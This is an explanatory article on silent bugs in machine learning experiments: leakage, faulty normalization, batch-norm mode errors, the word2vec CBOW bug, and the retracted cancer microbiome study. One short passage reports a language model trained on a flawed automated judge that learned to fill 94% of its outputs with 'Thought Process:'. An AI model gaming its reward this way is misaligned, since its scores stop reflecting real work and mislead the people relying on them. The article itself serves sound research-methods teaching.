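# Silent bugs in machine learning experiments and the cost of undetected false conclusions

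## What a silent bug is and why machine learning code hides it

A silent bug is an error in experiment code that raises no error message and leaves the output looking plausible. In machine learning, a program derives rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and the result is called a model. The field advances mainly by experiment. Researchers train models, measure how well they perform, and conclude that one method beats another or that some ingredient makes a difference. Code carries out nearly every step. Many coding errors are loud failures, meaning that they immediately cause a crash or an absurd result, such as an accuracy of 0%, and somebody soon fixes them. With a silent bug, the program runs to the end, trains a model and prints a number in the expected range. Anyone who reads that number may then draw a false conclusion, meaning a wrong answer to the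 experiment's question, whether it affirms an effect that does not exist or denies one that does.

### The parts of an experiment

Suppose a team is building a model that recognises road signs in photographs. Someone suggests trying to improve it by mirroring half the photographs at random during training to add variety, which is an easy change to make. The team runs an experiment to test whether mirroring helps. All figures in this example are illustrative.

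The data are 20,000 photographs, each labeled with one of 40 kinds of sign. Preprocessing code resizes them to the same dimensions and rescales their brightness to the same range, which is called normalization. The team then splits the photographs into three sets. The model learns from the 16,000 in the training set. The team uses the 2,000 in the validation set to choose between versions of the model, for instance to decide how long to train. The last 2,000 form the test set, which the team keeps out of both training and selection, because only photographs that played no part in building the model give a fair estimate of how it will perform on new ones. If information from the test set reaches training or selection, which is called data leakage, the measured performance is misleading.

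Training adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, in many small steps that lower the loss. The loss is a single number that measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. It suits the mathematics of training but is hard for people to interpret, so the team instead reports a metric, here accuracy, which is the share of test photographs that the model names correctly. To tell whether mirroring helped, the team needs to compare the model with a baseline, the same model trained without mirroring. Training also starts from random weights and takes the photographs in random order. To be able to repeat the run later, the team fixes a seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices.

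The baseline scores 94.0% and the version with mirroring 93.5%. The team concludes that mirroring does not help and drops it.

That conclusion is false. About 3% of the photographs show signs with an arrow to the left or the right. Mirroring a "turn left" sign turns it into a "turn right" sign, so the code should also swap the label, but the line that does this is missing. In training, left arrows therefore appeared equally often under both labels, and the model does no better than chance on the 60 arrow signs in the test set. It gets about 30 of them wrong, which lowers its accuracy by 1.5 points. With correct labels it would have scored 95.0%.

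Engineers make this kind of mistake in practice. In an interview for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), one engineer described new code for varying the training data in which two variables were swapped. Training accuracy was still high, and no one noticed the error until a colleague reviewed the code.

### From a faulty line to a wrong decision

The missing line leads to the abandoned idea through several steps, any of which can fail to occur. Software testers have worked out the early ones. The program must reach the faulty line, the line must make the program's internal state wrong, and the wrong state must carry through to the output. Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues (2018), in *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark*, illustrate this with a small program that finds the median of three numbers and on one path returns the second number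 where it should return the first. Given 3, 3 and 5, it still prints the right answer. They then examined 395 real defects in ordinary Java programs, which have no learning process that could compensate for a defect. Tests that passed even though a defect had corrupted the program's state outnumbered failing tests by 38 to one.

In an experiment, the chain continues after the wrong output. The wrong number has to change the answer to the question, and then somebody has to act on that answer. If mirroring had been worth four points, for example, the same bug would have cut the gain to 2.5 and the team would still have adopted it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, describe an error they caught just before anyone could act on it. They had trained language models to reason in Greek, but a default setting had switched off the models' written reasoning.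 Four processors ran for four hours in the wrong mode, and the results were saved under a filename that named the right one. "Nothing crashed, nothing warned," they write. They noticed because a figure that had earlier been 24% came out at 1.1%, and they threw the runs away before any of the numbers reached a table.

A bug in word2vec, a popular program that turns words into lists of numbers, affected published results. The program offers two training methods, CBOW, which predicts a word from its neighbours, and Skip-gram, which predicts the neighbours from the word. CBOW trains several times faster but had a reputation for worse results. İrsoy, Benton and Stratos (2020), in *Corrected CBOW Performs as well as Skip-gram*, traced this reputation largely to a missing division. The code averages the neighbours' numbers, but when it corrects them after an error, it doesn't divide the correction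 by the number of neighbours. In the researchers' own program, averaged over five tests of word similarity and analogy, Skip-gram scored 66.0, the faulty CBOW 64.7 and the repaired CBOW 68.9. The inventors of word2vec and several later groups had reported that Skip-gram did better, and anyone who chose it for that reason used more computing time than necessary.

### Why nobody notices

A payroll program is easy to test in one respect, because an accountant can say what the right output is. Software testers call such a source of correct answers an oracle. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) defines the oracle problem as the situation in which checking a test's result is extremely difficult or impossible. The problem is severe in machine learning. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, repeats an old remark by the computer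 scientists Davis and Weyuker that nobody would need to write such programs if the correct answer were known. Research makes the problem worse, because the team runs the experiment to find out whether mirroring helps and so has no known result against which to check a score of 93.5%.

Without an oracle, researchers tend to judge results by their expectations. Kirouane and Petrocheilos withdrew or corrected five of their own findings, each of which, they observe, had survived review because it "agreed with what we expected". A disappointing result may prompt a search for errors, but it also has many possible causes other than a bug. Selsam, Liang and Dill point out in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (2017) that a coding error can stall learning, but so can noisy data, a poor choice of model or numerical instability. These other problems are so common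 that people assume one of them is the cause, and the coding error can remain indefinitely.

Training also partly compensates for faults. In his widely read 2019 blog post *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, warned that neural network training fails silently, because a network with a mistake in its set-up will usually still train and just work somewhat worse. One of his examples is the mirrored picture with the unswapped label. The network may learn to recognise mirrored pictures, for instance from background details, and reverse its answers only for those, so that it still does quite well on ordinary ones. In the road-sign experiment, that would shrink the 1.5-point loss and make the bug even harder to see.

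Networks can learn despite surprisingly large errors in the training algorithm. Standard backpropagation sends error signals back through the same weights that carried the forward signal. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) deliberately replaced the weights on the return path with random ones, and the networks still learned. A programmer who did the same by accident could watch the loss fall and suspect nothing. The word2vec bug was similar, since the faulty correction still reduced the loss, only more slowly.

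A larger example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a checking program rewards a language model for right answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, report an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. The model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when the rewards were correct. A team whose checker was wrong that often, and who had no run with correct rewards for comparison, would see a gain of 67 percentage points and have little reason to look for a bug.

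This tolerance is not dependable. Another model in the same survey collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong. Some of the tolerance may also come from test questions that were already in a model's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used freshly generated calculation problems and found that only correct rewards brought steady improvement. Random rewards gave marginal and unstable gains, and reversed rewards made performance collapse. So a severe enough bug becomes obvious when the problems are new enough, and bugs stay silent when training still mostly works despite them.

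Whatever shift remains is hard to notice unless it is larger than the noise between runs. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) retrained models on five tasks, varying one source of randomness at a time over 200 seeds. The total spread was about as large as the typical improvement that a new publication reports, and the largest part came from which examples were in the data. The paper also found that a binomial formula describes this part well. For a model that is right 94% of the time on 2,000 test photographs, the formula gives a standard deviation of √(0.94 × 0.06 / 2,000), or about half a percentage point, which is as large as the gap the road-sign team measured.

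Larger models can be even noisier. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had been interpreting, and it could have hidden a bug that changed the score by three or four points.

### Silent does not mean harmful

In 2019 Maurizio Leotta and colleagues injected artificial faults into the code of two learning algorithms and ran the altered versions. About two thirds of the faults did not affect the results, and the group called these faults silent. Much as in the Java programs, no error reached the output. Faults that change a number without making it look wrong are also silent bugs, but they are not part of that two thirds. The number of silent bugs in a body of code is therefore a poor estimate of how many of its results are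 wrong, which is the figure that matters for most purposes.

The share also depends on which faults the experimenters plant and on what they compare. *Deep4ge* (2026), a collection of training records from deliberately damaged neural networks, treats a fault as detected when the damaged network's accuracy, over repeated trainings, differs statistically from that of the undamaged one. Three types of network scored between 0.83 and 0.87, where 1 would mean that the test data exposed every fault counted. These scores are far more encouraging than Leotta's figure, but they exclude the kinds of fault that never showed on any program of the same type. They also rely on comparison with an undamaged network, which a researcher with a silent bug doesn't have.

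### What the term leaves out

Poor experimental design can also produce a plausible number. If the road-sign team had trained the mirrored version for twice as long as the baseline, the comparison would have been unfair even if the code did exactly what the team intended. The team would need to fix the experiment's plan rather than its code.

Chance can produce a false finding even when the code is correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) divides ten runs of one algorithm, identical except for their random seeds, into two groups of five. The groups differed with a p-value of 0.0016, far below the usual threshold for significance. Running more seeds tends to remove a false difference like this, but it doesn't correct for a silent bug, which pushes every run the same way, and it can make the bug's false result look better established.

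An invented number is one that no run produced. A misattributed number is one the code did compute, but the write-up reports it for the wrong run, metric or experiment. In both cases the experiment code may be correct, and rereading it will not reveal the error.

Gaming a metric means exploiting a weakness in the scoring. People do this deliberately when they tune a system to the test, but training can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model trained on the verdicts of an automated judge that scored phrases introducing reasoning too highly. Eventually, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". A scoring bug can make gaming possible, but it distorts scores even if nothing exploits it.

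### Hard cases

A silent bug can leave an experiment's conclusion true. Greek writes 114,200 as 114.200, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos's scoring code read as a little over 114, so it marked correct answers wrong. This affected five answers out of 1,100, moved one score by 0.45 points and changed no finding. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) describes a similar case in Keras, a library many researchers use to build models, which displayed the wrong loss but used the correct one for training. Both bugs count as silent because the code was wrong and the output looked normal, regardless of whether the conclusion was true. The definition includes harmless bugs because the same code can do harm in another experiment. Few answers in the Greek test were in the thousands, but on a test with many large numbers, the same line of code could decide the result.

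A bug can also improve the method. İrsoy and colleagues found that word vectors from Gensim, a library containing the faulty CBOW code, beat their corrected version at judging the sentiment of sentences (86.7% against 85.3%) and at deciding whether a passage answers a question (70.7% against 68.6%). They suspect that chance in the tuning explains this. If the advantage were real, the score would correctly measure the program that ran, but a paper would wrongly credit it to the method it describes. Anyone who built the method from that description would fail to reproduce the result. Once someone found the bug, the faulty version would deserve its own test as a new method.

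The hardest case to classify is correct code that answers a different question. Commonsense scores had fallen by 3.0 points in all 12 of the models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had trained at that stage, apparently because of forgetting. When the models had to reply with a single letter instead of reasoning at length, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. The test had measured how the models expressed their answers as well as what they knew. This is a design flaw, because no line of code needed correcting. The setting that switched off the models' reasoning also did exactly what its code specified, but it is a bug because the researchers meant to run something else. The distinction depends on whether a researcher who was shown exactly what the program does would say it was supposed to do that. A careful reading of the code can find a bug, but it can't reveal a design flaw, because the code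 does what the researcher intended. To find a design flaw, the researcher has to ask what the number measures.

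## Data leakage and wrong evaluation splits

Data leakage occurs when information that would not be available in real use reaches the model or the people selecting it. Test photographs in the training set are one example. Some leaks are coding errors, such as two lines in the wrong order. Others are flaws in the experiment's design, which the code implements correctly. Both kinds usually inflate the score, so researchers have little reason to look for a mistake.

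### What counts as leakage

Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, considers a program safe only if it builds every learned transformation and every model from the training cases alone, then applies them unchanged to the test cases. The size of a leak is the leaky program's score minus the safe program's score on the same split.

A valid evaluation also requires that every input be available when the model makes its prediction, and that the test cases differ from the training cases in the way that future cases will. The same split can therefore be right for one claim and wrong for another. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives a medical example. A model meant to diagnose new patients must be tested on patients who are not in its training data, but if the model is meant to predict how a known patient's illness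 will develop, that patient's earlier records belong in the training set.

After collecting hundreds of papers affected by leakage, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a widely used list of eight types in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023): no separate test set, preprocessing on all the data, feature selection on all the data, duplicates, illegitimate features, training on data from after the test period, related records on both sides of the split, and a test set that doesn't represent the intended population.

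### Test cases in the training data

The crudest form of leakage is testing a model on its training data, with no separate test set. Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* that a nearest-neighbour classifier tested this way scores 100% whether or not it has learned anything useful. It gives each case the label of the most similar training case, which here is the case itself.

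Duplicates cause a partial version of the same error. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is right on 70% of new cases, a fifth of the test items are copies of training items, and the model always gets those copies right. The reported accuracy is then 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100% = 76%. In general, if a is the true accuracy and s the share of duplicates, the leak adds s(1 − a), so weaker models gain more. The same duplicates would add six points to this model's accuracy but only one point to that of a model with a true accuracy of 95%. They also shrink the gaps between models, since true accuracies of 70% and 75% would be reported as 76% and 80%.

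In CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 categories, 891 of the 10,000 test images have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, found them by using a neural network to match each test image with the most similar training image and then inspecting the pairs by eye. A common type of network had an error rate of 2.9% on these 891 images, compared with 26.1% on the whole test set. After Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images, the overall error rose to 29.2%.

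Leakage affects accuracy less when models are already accurate, as the formula predicts. On CIFAR-10, an easier dataset, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) counted 8% of test images as near-duplicates under a looser definition, but estimated their effect on accuracy at only 0.6 points.

Barz and Denzler retrained six types of network, and their ranking on CIFAR-100 stayed the same without the duplicates. All six were large enough to memorize the training data, so all had benefited from the duplicates. Comparisons are less reliable when some models can memorize more than others. Sharma copied 20% of the test rows into the training data and measured the change in AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, gained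 0.007. Random forests, which combine many decision trees and can memorize individual cases, gained 0.026. The leak would therefore have shifted a comparison of the two methods by about 0.02 in the forest's favor.

### Choosing features before the split

*The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009), a textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, gives a well-known worked example of leakage. The example uses cross-validation, in which the analyst divides the data into several parts, tests on each part in turn after training on the rest, and averages the results.

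In a simulation, each dataset has 50 samples in two equal classes, and each sample has 5,000 features, all random numbers unrelated to the class. No classifier can do better than a 50% error rate on new samples. The analyst first picks the 100 features that correlate most strongly with the class over all 50 samples, then cross-validates a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses only those features. Over 50 simulated datasets, the average cross-validation error was 3%.

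The mistake is in the first step, where the analyst selects features using the labels of every sample, including those that cross-validation later holds out. With 50 samples, the correlation between a random feature and the class varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√50, or 0.14. Among 5,000 features, the top hundred will reach roughly 0.3 or more by chance, and this correlation extends to the held-out samples because their labels were used in the selection. In the textbook's check of ten samples, the chosen features correlated with the class at 0.28 on average instead of zero. One such feature predicts the class poorly, but a hundred together separate the classes almost perfectly. If the analyst repeats the selection within each round, using only that round's training samples, the estimated error rate returns to about 50%.

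Brain research also has thousands of measurements per person and few people. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) tried to predict young people's attention problems from the connections between their brain regions. Without leakage, the predictions were worthless, with a correlation of 0.01 between predicted and actual values. Selecting the features on all participants, including those in the test set, raised the correlation to 0.48, high enough to look like a real finding. The same leak raised the correlation for age, which the scans do predict, only from 0.80 to 0.83. Sasse and colleagues mention a paper that claimed 91% accuracy in predicting suicidality in young people from brain scans. The journal retracted the paper because its feature selection was prone to leakage.

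The same mistake has little effect on ordinary tabular data with many more rows than columns. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) found a negligible effect at typical dataset sizes and an average AUC increase of 0.018 when there was more than one feature for every ten rows.

### When normalization on all the data matters

Textbooks often illustrate leakage with a milder error, in which the code rescales each feature using its mean and variance over the whole dataset before making the split. This breaks Sharma's condition because the test cases influence the values used in training, but it hardly ever matters. Roth ran the correct and leaky versions on 2,047 datasets, and the average change in AUC rounded to 0.000. Sharma also found no significant effect on eight datasets, either for rescaling or for filling missing values with a column's median.

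The effect is small because in a dataset of 1,900 rows, about the median in Roth's collection, one row contributes only 1/1,900 of the mean. The code also shifts and stretches a feature identically for positive and negative cases, which adds no information about the labels. Even with 50 rows, Roth measured an effect of only about 0.005.

The result changes when the calculation uses labels. Target encoding replaces each category in a column, such as a postcode, with the average label of the cases in that category. If a category has c cases and the code averages over the whole dataset, a test case's own label makes up about 1/c of its encoded value. Sharma demonstrated this by adding a column of random categories, which had no real predictive value. The leak raised the AUC of logistic regression by 0.059 with about two cases per category, 0.029 with five, and 0.006 with fifty. Normalization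 can also leak the label if the code normalizes each class or data source separately.

Data split by time are another exception. If prices rise over the years a dataset covers, a mean computed over all those years gives a model trained on the early ones information about later prices. Roth's and Sharma's results don't cover this case, because both preprocessing studies split their data at random.

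Leakage in preprocessing can even make a model look worse than it is. When Rosenblatt and colleagues corrected brain data for background variables using all participants instead of only the training participants, the correlation between predicted and actual values fell by 0.02 to 0.09. A researcher who made this mistake might wrongly conclude that an effect was too weak to pursue.

### Inputs that would not exist yet

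An illegitimate feature is an input that would be missing or pointless when someone used the model in practice. *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year*, by Ye and colleagues (2018), used medical records to predict who would develop high blood pressure, and reached an AUC of 0.870 on a later group of patients. In *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) pointed out that five of the model's six most important inputs were drugs for high blood pressure. The model may have been identifying patients who already had the condition but whose records did not yet show the diagnosis.

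The critics did not have a corrected score for that model, so their comment can't establish how much of the 0.870 was due to the leak. They did measure the effect of a similar leak in other data. A model that predicted which COVID-19 patients would enter intensive care had an AUC of 0.76 when its inputs included mechanical ventilation, which usually begins after admission. Without that input, the AUC was 0.64, and the share of predicted admissions that were correct fell from 49% to 17%. They argue that no statistical test would have identified the problem, because finding it requires knowing the order in which things happen to a patient.

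Even when the inputs are legitimate, the split can let a model train on data from the future. Suppose a team wants to forecast electricity demand and assigns days to the training and test sets at random. The model then predicts Tuesday's demand after training on Monday's and Wednesday's, but a real forecaster would not yet have Wednesday's data. Roth compared random splits with chronological ones on 14 datasets that had real dates. Random splitting raised AUC by 0.023 on average, but by almost nothing on datasets whose patterns did not change over time.

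### Related records and unrepresentative test sets

A model can gain an unfair advantage when the training and test sets contain records from the same person, even if none of the records are copies. Saeb and colleagues used recordings from smartphones carried by 30 people to recognise six activities, such as walking and climbing stairs. When they divided the records at random, the error rate was 2%, even with data from only two people. To estimate the error for a new user, each person's records must stay on one side of the split. With that split, the error was 27% with two people and fell to about 7% with all 30.

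Saeb and colleagues explain the mechanism with a hypothetical test for Parkinson's disease based on walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is nearly useless for diagnosing a fifth person. But if there are ten records of each person and the records are split randomly into training and test sets, the model can score 100% by learning to recognise the four people, for example by learning that anyone walking at 0.4 metres per second is healthy.

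The effect is smaller when records are more loosely connected or when few of them are connected. In the study by Rosenblatt and colleagues, placing siblings on both sides of the split changed almost nothing, because most participants had no relatives in the data. In a sample of only twins, doing so raised the correlations by 0.02 to 0.04.

A test set that differs from the intended population can give misleading results even if it shares no data with the training set. Early in the pandemic, many groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays and reported accuracies above 90%, but their images of infected and uninfected patients often came from different collections. Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, reproduced this situation. On test images from the same mixture of sources, 94% to 100%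 of the positive results were correct. They then swapped the sources, so that infected patients came from the collection that had previously supplied the uninfected ones. Four of the networks now found only 4% to 8% of the infected patients, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The networks had learned to tell the collections apart. Blacking out everything except the lungs made no difference, and the researchers concluded that the collections differed in their overall pixel values, such as contrast. With images from a single source, about 70% of positive results were correct, and this share fell much less on outside images.

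### Choosing a model by its test score

Information can also leak through the researcher's choices. A team that compares several models on the test set and keeps the best one has used the test set to build its model, even if no test case entered the training data. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (Roth, 2026) shows that this takes only a few lines of code. A loop trains two models and prints each one's test score, and the researcher reports the higher score.

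Suppose the road-sign team makes ten versions of its model, all with a true accuracy of 94% (the figures are again illustrative). Each score has the same standard deviation as before, about half a point. The best of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the team would report about 94.8%. The real inflation would be lower, because models tested on the same photographs tend to make the same errors, but it could still be as large as the half-point gap from which the team drew its conclusion about mirroring.

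Across Roth's 2,047 datasets, picking the best of ten model configurations by test score raised the AUC by 0.040 compared with picking one at random. Not all of that gain is leakage, because some configurations really are better than others. In a separate experiment, picking the best of ten random seeds, which hardly differ in real quality, added 0.059 on samples of 2,000 rows but only 0.005 on samples of 10,000. The gain from choosing among configurations was still 0.039 at 10,000 rows, which Roth attributes to real differences between them. The chosen model's score may therefore be close to accurate on large test sets, and inflated scores are mainly a risk on small ones.

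The remedy is to make modeling choices on the validation set and use the test set once, but this is hard to enforce across a field. Sasse and colleagues point out that researchers who share a popular dataset learn from each other's results on it, so a team can overfit to a test set it has never opened.

### Benchmark text in a language model's training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, and many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are also on the web, often with their answers. If a benchmark enters the training text, the result is the same as with duplicates across a split. But a researcher who tests someone else's model usually can't see the training data and didn't control the split, so checking their own code won't reveal the leak. Roth designed a software library that blocks training on test data, but acknowledges that the library cannot detect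 this kind of contamination.

Researchers can look for indirect evidence that a model has already seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?*, a 2025 study, gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 mathematics problems. The model reproduced the rest of the question word for word in more than half of the cases. It did not do this for any of the tested problems that were published after its release.

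This is strong evidence that the questions were in the training text. It is harder to establish how much they raised the model's score, because the model might have memorized a question without its answer, or might be able to solve a memorized problem anyway. A lower score on new problems does not establish this either, because those problems may be more difficult. Barz and Denzler could list the duplicates in CIFAR-100, replace them and measure the change, but outsiders can rarely do the same for a language model.

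### Civil war prediction

Political scientists came close to adopting a conclusion that depended on leakage. They have long tried to predict in which countries and years a civil war will begin. A standard dataset has 7,140 entries, one for each country and year, and wars began in only 116 of them. In 2016, *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset* (Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues) reported that random forests predicted these wars far better than logistic regression, the field's usual method. The paper's forest had an AUC of 0.91, while three established logistic regression models had between 0.77 and 0.82. The paper also reported that on later data from outside the original dataset, the forest identified nine of twenty wars and logistic regression identified none.

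Two critiques followed in 2018. In one, a comment also titled *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression*, Wang (2018) noticed that the area under the curve in one of the figures was 0.97 instead of 0.91. The team had drawn the curve from a random forest evaluated on its own training data. With cross-validation, Wang got 0.91 again, so the forest's advantage over logistic regression seemed to hold.

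In the other critique, *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About it*, Neunhoeffer and Sternberg trained the forest on the years up to 1989 and tested it on 1990 to 2000. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure for rare events on which guessing scores roughly the share of positive cases. The forest scored 0.43 on its own training data and 0.07 on the later years. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg also read the code that the team had posted for the test on outside data. The code drew 737 probabilities at random from the forest's predictions for the old dataset and compared them with the outcomes in the new one, without making any predictions for the new data.

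In *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues (2018) admitted the errors in the figures. They said that a team member had posted the wrong code and later lost parts of the original, but that a reconstruction gave similar results. They objected to dividing the data at 1989 because the end of the Cold War changed the pattern of civil wars. They stood by their findings, citing Wang's 0.91 and a separate study by Colaresi and Mahmood. This defence was reasonable at the time, since both analyses appeared to agree with them.

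Kapoor and Narayanan found that all three analyses shared a leak. The dataset had many gaps, and Muchlinski and colleagues had filled them in for the training and test data together. Colaresi and Mahmood had reused a filled-in version, as had Wang, so their results were not independent confirmation. Cross-validation could not correct the error because the leak was in the data before the first split. Sharma's finding that filling gaps with medians was harmless doesn't apply to every method. A method that draws on the other columns, including the outcome, can leave traces of the outcome in the filled-in values, much as target encoding does.

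A fourth paper claiming an advantage for complex models, by Kaufman and colleagues, used inputs that were proxies for the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors in all four papers, and the complex models no longer did substantively better than logistic regression in any of them. They noted that nobody could have found the leaks by reading the papers alone.

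## Errors in normalization, training and scoring code

Silent bugs can occur in the code that normalizes the data, trains the model or scores its answers. Leakage usually inflates a score, but these bugs can raise or lower it. A baseline score that is too low can mislead as badly as an inflated score.

### The cancer microbiome

Normalizing all the data together before a split is usually harmless, but normalization went badly wrong in one cancer study. In a 2020 *Nature* paper, Poore and colleagues searched for microbial sequences in 17,625 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of genetic sequences from tumors, normal tissue and blood. They trained models to recognize each type of cancer by its microbes and reported a distinctive signature for 32 of 33 types. Most of the models were 95% to 100% accurate, and for 20 types they worked on blood samples, which raised hopes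 of a blood test for cancer.

Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) became suspicious because many of the models relied on microbes never reported in humans, including species from the ocean and extreme environments. They found two errors, which they describe in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*.

The first error was in the raw counts. Sequencing machines produce short fragments called reads. Poore's team discarded the reads that matched the human genome and compared the rest with about 60,000 microbial genomes. In the three cancers that Gihawi and colleagues rechecked, this filtering left an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads in each sample. Many published bacterial genomes contain stretches of human DNA mislabeled as bacterial, so these human reads matched them. In 156 bladder samples, the original study counted an average of 560,000 reads from *Streptococcus*,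 while the reanalysis found 36.

The second error was in the normalization. Sequencing centers differ in their equipment and methods, which leaves differences between samples known as batch effects. Poore's team used Voom-SNM to remove them. This procedure should have put samples from different centers on a common scale without adding any information about the cancers, but it did add such information. For example, all 79 samples of adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, had a raw count of zero for the virus *Hepandensovirus*. After normalization, 71 of them had the value 3.078874655, and only 77 samples of any other kind had a value that low. A model could pick out 90% of the adrenal cancers by checking this one number, even though only one of the 17,625 samples contained any reads from the virus.

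Gihawi and colleagues then ran a known-answer test, in which researchers run the experiment code on a case whose correct result they already know. They selected 12,803 tumors and 66 microbes for which every raw count was zero, so no model could use the raw counts to tell the cancers apart. They replaced the zeros with the normalized values for the same entries and ran the original team's code. The median model recognised 94% of the tumors of its type and correctly rejected 90% of the others. Of the 32 models, 14 matched or exceeded the AUC of the published ones.

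The normalized table did not look wrong, because its entries were decimals with no everyday meaning and nobody expects a zero to stay zero after normalization. Holding out test samples did not protect against the error either, because the normalization had marked those samples too.

The original team defended its work in Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024), *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. They pointed out that cancer type was never an input to the normalization step. Within each of seven sequencing centers, models trained on raw and normalized data were equally accurate and relied on similar microbes. The team also estimated that only about 1% of their microbial genomes contained human DNA, and objected that their critics had used a human reference genome that did not exist in 2020. New analyses with cleaned databases again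 found microbes specific to cancer types.

A correction can encode the cancer type without receiving it, which weakens the first point. If one center sequenced most of the samples of some cancer, any shift that the procedure applies to that center's samples also marks the cancer. *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, a later review, names center effects that correlate with clinical variables as a main source of false signals in samples with few microbes. It is uncertain whether this happened here, since Gihawi and colleagues could not say exactly where the procedure had gone wrong. The comparison within centers shows that the models could work without normalization, but the raw counts had their own error, so the models may have been classifying human DNA. Neither argument explains how a table of zeros could yield accurate models. The new analyses provide evidence on whether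 cancers have distinctive microbes, but they can't correct the 2020 data.

*Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024 because of these criticisms, according to a 2025 correction to another paper that had cited it (Pentimalli, Krstic-Demonacos and colleagues, *Correction*). *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* later extended the recount to 5,734 samples from 25 cancers and found that the original counts were often more than 1,000 times too high.

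By then at least a dozen other studies had used the data. One offered a 15-microbe signature for predicting breast cancer survival. Its model included *Methanothermus*, which lives in very hot deep-sea vents. Another reported different microbial communities in the breast tumors of Asian, Black and white women. A third predicted survival and response to drugs, but its authors retracted it in September 2025 after repeating their analysis with updated methods and failing to reproduce their results (Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin, 2025, *Retraction Note*). *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, another review, adds that the 2020 paper had sped up early clinical work. Groups that downloaded the finished table could not have found the fault by checking their own code.

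### Batch normalization in the wrong mode

Many neural networks also normalize their internal values. A batch normalization layer subtracts a mean from each value and divides by a standard deviation. During training, it computes both from the current batch, the group of examples being processed together, and keeps running averages of them. When the network is in use, the layer should apply the stored averages instead, so that each prediction depends only on its own input. In PyTorch, a neural network library, the programmer switches between these modes with one short line of code. If that line is missing before the test, the layer keeps using statistics from the current batch, so each prediction also depends on the other examples in the batch.

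Suppose a value inside the network is 12 for stop signs and 8 for all other signs, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 during training. The correct mode normalizes with these training statistics, so a stop sign becomes +1 and any other sign becomes −1. The wrong mode uses the mean and standard deviation of each test batch. If half the batch is stop signs, these are also 10 and 2, and the score is still right. But if the test file lists all the stop signs together, a batch of them has a mean of 12, so every stop sign becomes 0 and the value no longer identifies it as a stop sign.

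*TaskNorm* (2020) showed this in few-shot learning, where a model learns new categories from a handful of examples. When normalization used statistics from the test batch, accuracy dropped sharply if the researchers tested one example or one category at a time. How they grouped the test examples made no difference with the other forms of normalization they tried.

Leaving batch normalization in training mode during testing can even raise the score if the batches are well mixed. *Learning to Propagate Labels* (2018) observed that few-shot methods tend to do better when their batch normalization shares information between test examples than when they treat each example separately. Some researchers share information this way on purpose, which is legitimate if future cases will also arrive in mixed batches. A researcher who forgot to switch to evaluation mode would see a slightly inflated score.

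### A loss averaged the wrong way

For each batch, training computes a gradient, which describes how to change every weight to lower the loss. A batch for a large language model often doesn't fit in a processor's memory, so the code splits it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each, adds the gradients together and only then updates the weights. This technique, called gradient accumulation, should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once.

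Many programs calculated the loss incorrectly when they split a batch into micro-batches. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the loss should be an average over all the tokens in the batch. The faulty code averaged the loss within each micro-batch and then averaged those averages. The two calculations agree only when every micro-batch has the same number of tokens.

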